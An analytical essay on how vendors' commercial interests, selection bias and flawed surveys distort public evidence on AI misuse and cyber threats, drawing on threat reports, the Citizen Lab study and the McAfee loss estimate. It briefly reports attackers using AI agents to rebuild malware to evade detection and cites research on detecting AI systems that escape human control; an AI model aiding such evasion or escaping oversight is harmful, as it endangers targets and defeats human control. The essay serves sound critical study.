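# How commercial incentives shape the public evidence on AI misuse and security risk

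## Who produces public evidence on AI misuse, and what they sell

AI misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, hacking or image abuse. Most public knowledge of it comes from threat reports, in which a company or agency publicly describes attacks or attackers it has seen. Security firms have published many of these reports since about 2010. AI developers, the companies that train and offer AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), began publishing them later. OpenAI had been doing so for two years when it issued *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

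Nearly all of these companies are vendors, which here means they sell something that a reported threat makes more attractive. Security firms sell protection, and AI developers sell models with safeguards. This commercial interest is a reason to check a vendor's claims, but it doesn't prove them false. Some warnings from 2025 rested on poor evidence but described attacks that had become common by late 2026.

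### What each producer can see and what it wants

Vendors are not the only producers, and the others have interests too, though usually smaller ones.

| Producer | What it can see | What it sells or wants | A finding that would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms | Customers' networks and the malicious software found there | Protection and paid intelligence | The threat is rare, or cheap precautions stop it |
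| AI developers | Accounts and conversations on their own models | Models, customers' trust, favourable regulation | Their safeguards often fail |
| Sellers of AI safeguards, such as deepfake detectors | Material that customers submit, and their own tests | Detection and filtering tools | The harm happens where nobody runs the tool |
| Governments | Crime reports, secret intelligence, data the law compels companies to hand over | Budgets, powers, a public that follows advice | An official warning was wrong |
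| Academics and independent research centres | Public data, experiments, victims who ask for help | Publications, grants, influence | There is no effect to publish |
| Journalists | Documents, leaks, whatever sources tell them | Readers and exclusives | The event was ordinary |
| Incident databases | Mostly cases that someone has already made public | Coverage, users, funding | Many entries have little to do with AI |

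Security firms collect, analyse and sell information about attackers and their methods, a business known as cyber threat intelligence. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) describe three products: free public reports, fuller reports for subscribers, and custom protection at a much higher price. They regard the free reports mainly as advertising for the other two. Buyers cannot easily measure how well a firm protects its customers, so the firm shows its skill by publicly analysing a dramatic attack. The free reports are also useful to other organisations, because many list indicators of compromise, technical traces such as an address or a file fingerprint, which those organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has reached them.

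Each threat intelligence vendor sees only a small part of attackers' activity. Bouwman and colleagues had full access to the paid data of two leading vendors and found that the two overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0 percent on the attackers they tracked. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites this result and infers that paid data add little coverage. But the small overlap is at least as consistent with the two vendors seeing different parts of the same activity. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how far attackers' behaviour identifies them, notes that commercial data often come from a single provider, which severely restricts their coverage. Vendors also sponsor much of the research on whether threat intelligence is worth its price. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) calls for careful scrutiny of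 that research but says the funding does not necessarily invalidate the data.

Only the developer of an AI model can read what attackers typed into it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic's attribution of the attacks points to Russia, which agrees with earlier public reporting on the group. The group also broke into suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July 2026. Outsiders can therefore compare two companies' descriptions of the break-ins, but they have only Anthropic's account of what the attackers did with its model, Claude.

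A developer can see only how people use its own service. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam on Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of men at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI was relying mainly on those messages and could not verify the sums. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of a wider effort that ran Chinese models on its own machines. Such models are often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so their developers cannot see how people use them.

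The research and advisory firm Forrester, in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, describes AI developers' threat reports as marketing that shows customers the company noticed the abuse, stopped it and added protections. Forrester also considers the reports valuable because they contain evidence that only the model's provider could have collected. Forrester itself sells advice on such matters, and the article ends by inviting clients to book a session. Publishing a striking case makes the model look capable and the company watchful, but it also raises the question of how the attacker got so far. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that escape human control. They conclude that investigators should treat AI companies as interested parties, even when the companies publish safety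 evaluations.

Companies and governments also issue warnings about the future. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of the danger that AI-enabled cyberattacks pose to hospitals and businesses (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Intelligence agencies may know things that no company knows, but they may also be repeating what companies told them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024), for example, relied on figures from Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike to describe which parts of civil society state-sponsored hackers target, so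 the agency and the two companies are not three independent sources.

Governments, unlike the other producers of evidence, can compel disclosure. Anthropic publishes its threat reports by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it to publish figures on content moderation and complaints.

Security firms hold far more data than independent research centres but follow their business interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot* praises the work of independent groups such as the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists, but notes how much shortages of money and staff limit it. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge that independent centres are selective too, favouring cases that involve civil society. Independent researchers also have interests of their own. Bollinger and colleagues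 call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable step available, and that money would pay for work like theirs.

Incident databases depend on other producers for their evidence. Bollinger and colleagues rate them as easy to use and of medium value for detection. A database compiled from news stories will lack whatever the journalists left out.

### From an attack to a published case

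An attack becomes a public case only if someone is in a position to see it, because they hold the logs, the infected machine or the attacker's account. That person or company then has to detect it among a mass of ordinary activity, and someone has to decide to publish it. Cases drop out at every stage, and not at random.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 attacks occur in a year, 100 on companies and 900 on individuals. Companies employ security staff and individuals mostly do not, so suppose someone detects 50% of the attacks on companies and 10% of those on individuals. That gives 50 company cases and 90 individual cases. Suppose also that those who hold these cases publish 40% of the company cases and 5% of the individual ones, because a break-in at a bank interests their customers more than a pensioner's stolen password. The public record then contains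 20 attacks on companies and, on average, 4.5 on individuals. Companies make up about 82% of the published cases, although they suffered 10% of the attacks.

Nobody in the example has exaggerated or lied. Changing how the publishers select cases would help less than one might expect. If they published 40% of both groups, the record would hold 20 cases from companies and 36 from individuals. Companies would still make up 36% of the record because so many attacks on individuals went unnoticed.

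Trends are distorted in the same way. If detection of attacks on individuals improves from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the number of published attacks on individuals doubles, even though attacks have not increased. To turn a count into a rate, readers need a denominator, the total to divide it by. The denominators in this example are 100 and 900, but in practice they are usually unknown, and they cannot be worked out from the published cases.

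AI developers are fairly open about how they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. In another 2026 analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and explained that it included only the banned accounts on which it had enough detail. OpenAI reported on an influence campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) because it was more elaborately built than earlier ones, though it had apparently reached only small audiences. These are sensible ways to choose cases for other investigators to read about, but they don't produce a representative sample. A reader who takes the published cases as typical will overestimate how much misuse is espionage and underestimate how much is petty fraud.

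### Selection, inflation, suppression and definition

The invented example shows selection bias, in which the cases that people report differ systematically from the cases that occur. This is different from threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as larger, newer or more certain than the evidence supports. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, who studied selection in 700 threat reports, point out that earlier scholars had paid much more attention to inflation. This may be partly because a careful reader can often catch inflation in a single document by comparing the headline with the evidence under it. Selection bias cannot be detected from any one document, because every report in a badly skewed collection can be accurate.

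People with nothing to sell also exaggerate threats. In October 2026 hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the attacks "may have been facilitated by agents", and linked to an encyclopaedia page that did not mention AI agents. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) discusses this alongside a story in which the Associated Press acknowledged that it was unclear whether AI had played any role, then quoted an academic on the growing danger of AI-enabled attacks. Experts who spoke to Politico thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices left needlessly exposed to the internet.

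A third distortion is suppression, where a company keeps quiet about its own failures. Forrester observes that security firms disclose breaches of their own systems only when forced to. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it holds the records that would show how often its safeguards let an attacker through. Unlike in ordinary selection, the company knows about a specific case and has a motive to hide that case in particular.

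The last distortion arises in deciding what is a threat, before any cases are counted. Anthropic sorts misuse into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Distillation matters to the public because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it harms Anthropic's business first, and fraud victims drawing up their own list would probably have left it out.

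The word "AI" is just as flexible. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, among other things, but much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local staff who did not know whom they were working for. (The Record, which published the article, belongs to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future.) The operation was an AI threat if the term covers any operation whose members used AI, but the case is doubtful if AI must have been decisive. The broader definition also guarantees a rising count, because criminals and propagandists are adopting AI for routine work, as other people are.

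### How far a report should move a reader

Given all this, how much should a reader's opinion change when a vendor announces a new threat? The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat questions of this kind with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25:

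odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the threat is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it equals one, the report was just as likely either way and should change nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of attack is real. A firm that sells protection against it then announces that the attack is real. The firm would publish with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.6 if it were not, since an ambiguous case also makes a good story. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the reader should now believe in the threat at about 27%. If the announcement came instead from a source whose findings outsiders check before publication, those probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1. The ratio would then be 8, the odds would rise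 to 2, and the reader's belief should rise to about 67%.

The commercial firm in this example is the more likely of the two to publish a real threat, but its announcement is weak evidence because it would often have made the same announcement even if the threat were not real. It would take more than five such announcements to match the single checked one, and then only if each firm had reached its conclusion independently, because firms that repeat another firm's figure add no new evidence.

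By the same arithmetic, if a firm that is eager to publish reports no attack, belief that one happened should fall from 20% to about 6%. This holds only if the firm could have seen the attack, so a security firm's silence about attacks on non-customers is very weak evidence that none happened.

Statements against a company's interest are stronger evidence, because a company seldom publishes something that hurts it unless it is true. If a developer would admit a certain failure with probability 0.3 when it had happened and 0.02 when it had not, the admission is 15 times as likely when the failure is real, and a reader who thought the failure 20% likely should raise that to about 79%. OpenAI's remarks that it could not verify the scammers' takings and that the Russian campaign reached few people are somewhat against its interest, since both make its work look less important. Anthropic's statement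 that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, were involved in only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, somewhat favors the company. Anthropic credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing what attackers can do with it, but it could make the same statement if misuse had gone undetected, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Even admissions call for some caution, since a small one does a company little harm and may lead readers to trust its larger claims.

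Rival companies can't always be relied on to expose each other's omissions. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed how interested parties supply verifiable information to a decision-maker. Competition among the parties is generally not enough to make up for what each leaves out if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Security firms and AI developers compete for customers, but their interests largely coincide on whether AI-enabled attacks are a serious matter, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would be. Independent evidence is therefore needed from producers who gain nothing from the answer and can obtain data without the subject's consent. This need is more familiar in medicine, where researchers have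 studied the influence of industry funding for decades, than in computer security.

None of this justifies rejecting a claim because a vendor made it, which would be the *ad hominem* fallacy. The announcement from the firm with the ratio of 1.5 still strengthened belief in the threat. In the formula, ignoring that announcement means setting the ratio at exactly one, which assumes the firm would be equally likely to announce the threat whether or not it existed. Counting the announcement as evidence against the threat assumes the firm is more likely to announce it when it doesn't exist. Either could be true of a particular firm, but that would need evidence. Readers can also check the evidence a firm supplies. If a threat report lists file fingerprints and a hospital finds one of those files on its own server, the hospital no longer needs to trust the firm about that file.

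## What cyber threat reports left out: attacks on civil society, 2009–2018

The most detailed study of selection bias in threat reports concerns civil society (activists, journalists, dissidents and non-profit organisations). *A tale of two cybers* begins with Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident studying in Canada. In October 2018 the Citizen Lab, a small university unit rather than a security company, announced that it had found Pegasus on his phone. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments, and the Citizen Lab said the operator was very probably working for Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz had been planning a social media campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul the day after the announcement.

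Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay think this is typical. They expect firms to publish the attacks most likely to impress a buyer, since free reports advertise paid services. They derive three criteria for publication from public statements, earlier research and one interview with a researcher at a prominent firm. The attack should use an unusual technique, such as exploiting a software flaw that has no fix yet. The victim should be prominent, which in practice means belonging to a group that buys security products: governments, armed forces and large companies, mostly in rich countries. The attacker should be one the audience already fears, such as a rival state or a group known from the news.

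Attacks on civil society usually fail at least two of these criteria. Activists have weak defences, so cheap and familiar tricks work on them. They also have little money to spend on protection.

### What the commercial reports covered

To test this, the three authors collected every public report they could find on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They recorded who the victims were, where they lived and whom each report blamed, and compared the results with three hypotheses.

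The first hypothesis was that firms under-report threats to civil society. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discuss such a threat. It is the main subject of 22 (4%), a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in the other 30. Under criteria set in advance, a small proportion would confirm the hypothesis and a majority would refute it. But nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks falls on civil society, so 13% may be far too low or about right. Unbiased reporting would also have met the criterion for confirmation, unless civil society suffered most of the world's targeted attacks. The result is therefore about as likely under unbiased reporting as under under-reporting, so it does little to show which occurred.

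The figures on commercial spyware are more informative because they can be compared with the Citizen Lab's findings. The Citizen Lab found servers that control such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 countries in 2018, and documented its use against civil society in 22 countries. Only 8 of the 629 commercial reports track who was using commercial spyware against whom, and only 2 of those mention civil society. The server counts don't measure the number of victims, but the servers spread to many more countries and the firms published very little about it.

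The second hypothesis was that reports favour victims in rich countries. When firms did report attacks on civil society, they described three operations in Egypt and none elsewhere in Africa or in South America. The independent centres described twelve cases in five African countries and six in four Latin American ones. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a helpline for activists and journalists, and the problems that callers reported between January 2016 and May 2018 were spread much more evenly across the world. The paper notes that a helpline and a collection of reports are hard to compare. However, 25 commercial reports covered victims in China, which is not one of the rich countries the hypothesis had in mind. The paper explains this result by its third hypothesis.

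That hypothesis was that firms concentrate on the main adversaries of their largely North American audience. The commercial reports assigned 40 campaigns against civil society to a particular country:

| Country blamed | Commercial reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 (88%) | 6 (35%) |
| Other countries | 5: Vietnam (3), North Korea, Lebanon | 11: Ethiopia (3), Mexico (3), Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

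None of the seven other governments in the independent reports appears in the commercial ones. This is the clearest contrast in the study, although the numbers are small. It doesn't show that 35% is more accurate than 88%, because independent centres are selective too, and they learn of many attacks from people who know to ask them for help. The study uses the independent reports only as evidence that there were attacks firms could have reported and did not. A handful of well-documented cases from Ethiopia or Mexico is enough to show that the attacks happened, but it is harder to establish that firms could have reported them, because that depends on what the firms had seen.

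### APT28 and two attacks on Tibetans

The authors therefore looked closely at three operations. In the first, which the Citizen Lab called Tainted Leaks, hackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and released them with false passages inserted. The Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence pointing to APT28, the hacking group that broke into the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 US election. American prosecutors say APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence.

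Two investigations had measured whom the group was attacking. In the phishing campaign around Tainted Leaks, the Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, just behind governments at 24%. The security firm SecureWorks examined a similar campaign from 2016 and put civil society at 36%, second to military targets at 41%. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mention civil society at all, and only two give it priority. (The paper says that 39 reports omit it, but 57 minus 15 is 42, which also fits the 74% it gives.)

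Fifteen of the 57 reports, or 26%, mentioned civil society, which made up 21% and 36% of targets in the two measured campaigns. These percentages are not directly comparable, because firms usually describe campaigns against several kinds of target. A rate of 26% would fit unbiased reporting if each report described one victim chosen at random. Suppose instead that each report drew on five randomly chosen targets. If civil society made up 21% of targets, the chance that a report included at least one civil society target would be 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%. At 36%, the chance would be 89%. Between 39 and 51 of the 57 reports should then have mentioned civil society. The true expected figure may be lower, because both measured campaigns were attempts to steal email passwords, a method that suits individuals, and APT28's other operations may have hit fewer activists. Still, chance is unlikely to explain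 a shortfall from about 39 to 15.

Ignorance does not fully explain why firms left out these attacks either. FireEye's 2014 report on APT28, the first commercial report on the group, noted that it targeted journalists. In FireEye's later survey of the group's activity from 2014 to 2017, the only civil society target was the famous band Pussy Riot. However, the 36% figure comes from SecureWorks, so at least one vendor measured the problem and published the result. It did so a day after its competitor CrowdStrike revealed the break-in at the Democratic National Committee. The paper takes the timing as a sign that firms prefer famous victims, though newspapers time their stories in much the same way.

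The second operation was crude. An unknown attacker spent roughly $1,000 over about a year and a half trying to steal the passwords of Tibetan activists. As the theory predicts, no firm reported it. But six months after the Citizen Lab reported it, Recorded Future published a thorough report on another campaign against Tibetans, which it attributed to the same attacker. The authors count this as support too, because the attacker's technique had improved, even though the victims were just as poor and the attacker just as obscure as before. If meeting one of the three criteria is sometimes enough, the theory can fit nearly any result.

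The third operation gives the best evidence that firms found attacks on civil society and left them out of their reports. A group called Tropic Trooper had attacked Tibetan organisations as well as Asian governments and companies. Five commercial reports discuss the group, and none mentions civil society. Yet PwC's report quotes earlier Citizen Lab research on the group, and a Trend Micro report lists a domain name containing "tibetnews" among its indicators of compromise. The authors acknowledge that this is not proof. An analyst may have listed the domain without considering whom it was meant to deceive.

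All three operations came from Citizen Lab reports, so each was certain to have targeted civil society, and the comparison could reveal omissions by firms but not by the Citizen Lab. A fairer comparison would have included some attacks on activists that firms discovered first.

Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, and Maschmeyer held a fellowship there, according to his 2018 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, funded the study, which ends by urging foundations to give more attention to attacks on civil society in their grant-making. The authors declared no conflict of interest. These ties are a reason to check the work, and the published data make that easier.

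### Other explanations for the gap

The authors call their analysis of the 700 reports a "hoop test". A theory that fails such a test is ruled out, but one that passes may still be wrong, because rival theories can pass too, as several do here.

The most serious rival explanation is that firms publish what they see, and they mainly see attacks on their customers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and nine partner agencies, in 2024 guidance on protecting civil society, blamed poor measurement of these threats on missing data from security sensors and on civil society's limited access to the products that large organisations use. A firm whose software is not on an activist's laptop will probably never learn of an attack on it. Money is still the underlying cause, since the activist could not afford the software, but the firm has not chosen to leave anything out. Asking it to publish more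 would therefore achieve nothing, though installing free sensors might help.

Some attacks also take longer to discover than others. *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (Oppenheimer, 2024) measured the delay between attack and disclosure for attacks by and against the governments of the Five Eyes countries. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the aim was to steal information, alter it or block access to it. A website shutdown is easy to notice, whereas spies try to stay hidden. Oppenheimer argues that the attacks still missing from the public record probably resemble those that took longest to surface, and so are least likely to be the work of non-state hackers or to aim at blocking access. Since that description fits spying on companies as well as spying on dissidents, slow discovery can explain why many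 attacks on civil society are missing, but not why security firms would miss more of them than of other espionage.

The Internet Society's *For the Common Good* (2026) observes that non-profit organisations themselves often avoid talking about cyberattacks because they fear for their reputation. Researchers' enjoyment of technical puzzles may also influence which attacks they write about. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay note in a footnote that threat reporting could be seen as a kind of academic work, with similar results. An analyst who wants other analysts' respect will write about ingenious malware and ignore a fake login page, regardless of who the victim is or what the sales department wants.

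### What paying customers receive

Paid reports could help separate these explanations. If attacks on civil society are as rare in paid reports as in free ones, firms either do not see the attacks or do not study them. If they are much more common in paid reports, firms know about the attacks and choose not to report them publicly.

Outsiders seldom get to see paid threat reports. Hagen, in *The CTI Oligopoly’s Contractual Firewall*, examined the public contract terms of 15 providers and found that 12 prohibit customers from passing the material on and the other three restrict it. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, gained access because one of them worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. They had to conceal the names of the organisation and both vendors. They analysed 7,308 paid reports from 2013 to 2018 and found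 that civil society was the third most covered of 16 sectors, behind government/military targets and financial services.

This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that civil society could not afford such services. It counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which firms ignore people who cannot pay. A bank or a foreign ministry may well pay to read about attacks on activists, since the same hackers may target it next. The finding fits the idea that firms know of these attacks and select among them when deciding what to publish. The researchers also note that vendors publish only a small fraction of their paid reports, as marketing.

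The ranking is not decisive, though. The customer had chosen which topics to subscribe to, which probably affected it. The category also included international organisations, which are often neither poor nor obscure. Third place among 16 sectors could easily mean a share no higher than the 13% that Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay found in public reports. A decisive comparison would require applying the same classification to one vendor's paid and free reports from the same years, and nobody seems to have done this.

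This study also found the small overlap between vendors mentioned earlier. It compared two vendors' indicators of compromise for 22 attackers that both claimed to track. The overlap averaged 2.8% for network addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file fingerprints, and the highest for any attacker was 21%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other. Labelling may explain part of the low overlap, because vendors name attackers differently and the team could match only about 30% of the indicators to an attacker on a common list.

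A second comparison, based on indicators, avoids the problem of names. In the last five months of 2018, the larger vendor had 13% of the smaller one's indicators, and the smaller had 1.3% of the larger one's. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice, and a similar estimate is possible here. If each vendor's indicators were a random draw from all those that existed, the larger vendor would have about 13% of the total and the smaller about 1.3%. Together they would have about 14%, leaving about 86% that neither had seen. This estimate understates their coverage because the draws are not random, and vendors with different customers will share fewer indicators than chance would suggest. But even if their combined coverage were several times higher, two of the most expensive services on the market would be missing a large part of what they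 look for.

Customers put little pressure on vendors to do better. High-end subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, yet the 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried far more about false alarms, which waste their analysts' time, than about attacks the vendor had missed. Buyers would also struggle to judge coverage. *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a blog post from within the field, says they cannot find out where a vendor has placed its sensors. Some buyers allow for bias. One interviewee, who led an intelligence team at an oil and gas company, warned that "a US-based provider will never report on US spying activities".

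Free sources have the same weakness. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), which measured a broad range of public and commercial feeds, also found serious limits to their coverage and accuracy. The two paid services in that study mostly repackaged cheap or free data, so the study is weaker evidence about expensive services. Some evidence suggests that pooling information without a commercial motive adds to what vendors know. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community that shared data on threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

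### Since 2018

No one appears to have repeated the study on reports published after 2018 or rebutted it in detail. Thales, a French defence and security vendor, agrees in *Civil society* that leading intelligence firms pay little attention to attacks on this sector, perhaps because it lacks the money to buy their services. This is mildly against the company's interest, but the page also cites the Abdulaziz case and may just be repeating the 2020 study.

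Some vendors have since published more. The 2024 guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners cites Microsoft's finding that non-governmental organisations and think tanks were state hackers' second most frequent targets in 2023, after the information technology sector. The neglect may therefore have lessened, although many think tanks are wealthy and close to governments. The guidance still follows the old pattern of blame. Its summary cites industry reports that these attacks come mainly from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and only an appendix adds that research by think tanks points to numerous other countries.

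Independent groups still produce much of the evidence on these other countries. In August 2026 Apple warned a number of Serbians that spyware had probably targeted their phones, and 12 of them turned to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group. *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Citizen Lab then confirmed Pegasus on a student protester's phone, and that Amnesty International confirmed a different spyware program in at least two other cases. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified the rector of the University of Belgrade as another victim. Apple could see signs of the attacks because it runs the service, but the public learned the details from non-profit organisations. *New Windows malware targets Azerbaijani civil society* (Barrueto, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation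 by Access Now, the Citizen Lab and FixProject into attacks on the families and colleagues of imprisoned dissidents. The malware was new, so the case would have met the first of the three criteria for a commercial report.

Researchers still treat vendors' reports as representative of attacks worldwide. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023, many by security firms such as Kaspersky and Trend Micro. They acknowledge possible selection bias but consider the collection a "representative sample". They describe a steady decline in attacks since 2021, but the number of reports in their collection also fell, from 207 in 2020 to 74 in 2023, and they suspect that recent attacks are missing from it. They also conclude that China attacked the United States 31 times as often as the United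 States attacked China, a ratio based on 62 published cases against two. China may well attack more, but an American operation enters the collection only if someone outside the US government discovers it and is willing to publish.

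## Surveys and loss totals, from cybercrime to AI-enabled fraud

Many estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from surveys. In principle, a survey avoids the selection bias of threat reports, because a random sample includes people whose cases no security firm would write up. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why surveys are nonetheless a poor way to estimate monetary losses. Both worked at Microsoft, which could have benefited from high estimates because it sold security products, or from low ones because it also sold the operating system that much malware attacked.

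### How one answer becomes $10 billion

If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate cybercrime losses in a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One reported loss of $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. The person who reported it may be lying, misremembering, or counting a dispute with an online shop as fraud, and the researchers usually cannot check.

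Such errors do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people really were victims and lost $500 each. The correct total is then $2 billion. If one of the other 980 invents a loss of $50,000, the estimate jumps to $12 billion. Even if all 20 real victims denied their losses, the estimate would fall by only $2 billion.

Florêncio and Herley slightly overstate their case when they say that the bias is always upward. False answers do bias estimates upward when most people have no losses to understate. But losses are very uneven, and a small survey will often miss the few people who lost the most, so its estimate can easily be too low even if everyone answers truthfully.

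Loss surveys are less reliable when few people are victims. If losses were as concentrated as American wealth, one person in a survey with 20 victims would account for about half of the estimate. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, as much as half of the reported losses could be invented. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer the survey, the estimated share of victims will be about five times the true share.

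In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 Americans on identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it did not match the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the $15.6 billion loss total, bringing it to about $53 billion, close to the FTC's totals of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Those two totals may therefore have depended on a few similar bad answers.

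Readers can check for this problem by comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In the invented example, the false answer raises the mean among reported victims from $500 to about $2,900, but the median stays at $500. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without the median or another measure of concentration, and give no weight to a survey whose methods are secret.

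### McAfee's trillion dollars

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion to data theft and cybercrime in 2008. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) investigated the origin of the number for the news organisation ProPublica. A marketing company had surveyed about 1,000 executives for McAfee, and researchers at Purdue University had analysed the answers and helped write a report. The executives estimated that their companies had lost intellectual property worth $4.6 billion in total, an average of $4.6 million each.

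The trillion-dollar figure appeared only in McAfee's press release, not in the report. A group of the company's technology, marketing and sales staff produced it by multiplying the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At an average loss of $4.6 million, a trillion dollars implies about 217,000 companies, so they scaled up each reported dollar about 217 times, far less than in the consumer example. The answers themselves were a greater weakness, because a company whose designs have been copied still has the designs, may not know about the theft, and can only guess whether the thief will profit from them.

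Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw the figure in a draft of the press release a few days before publication and raised concerns. McAfee says Purdue never told it the data could not support the figure. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor listed in the report as a contributor, said he would have objected if he had known.

The White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review* of May 2009 put the highest industry estimate at $1 trillion. Its footnote cites McAfee's press release but describes the figure as a projection from a survey by Purdue's security centre, which made it look more like university research than it was. President Obama used the number in a speech. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, later told Maass and Rajagopalan that Purdue's involvement had reassured her, and that she now tended not to use the figure. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, the director of the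 National Security Agency, cited the $1 trillion figure while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

Alexander also credited the security firm Symantec with an estimate that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, but Symantec had only repeated the number. The reporters traced it to the FBI, which pointed to a Justice Department document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which cited the FBI.

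McAfee later paid for another study, whose estimate was about a third of the original, according to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*. Publishing such a large reduction went against McAfee's interest, though it came after years of criticism. Morgan (2020), in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, insists that the original trillion-dollar estimate was right. Morgan edits a magazine for Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes its own cost estimates.

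### Separating the costs

Britain had a similar dispute. In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer BAE, estimated for the government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers, including Ross Anderson, what anyone actually knew. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, divide the cost to society into three parts:

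- Direct losses fall on particular victims, such as money taken from an account and the time spent restoring access to it.
- Indirect losses arise because the crime exists at all, for example when people avoid online banking out of fear.
- Defence costs pay for prevention and enforcement, including antivirus software, spam filters and police work.

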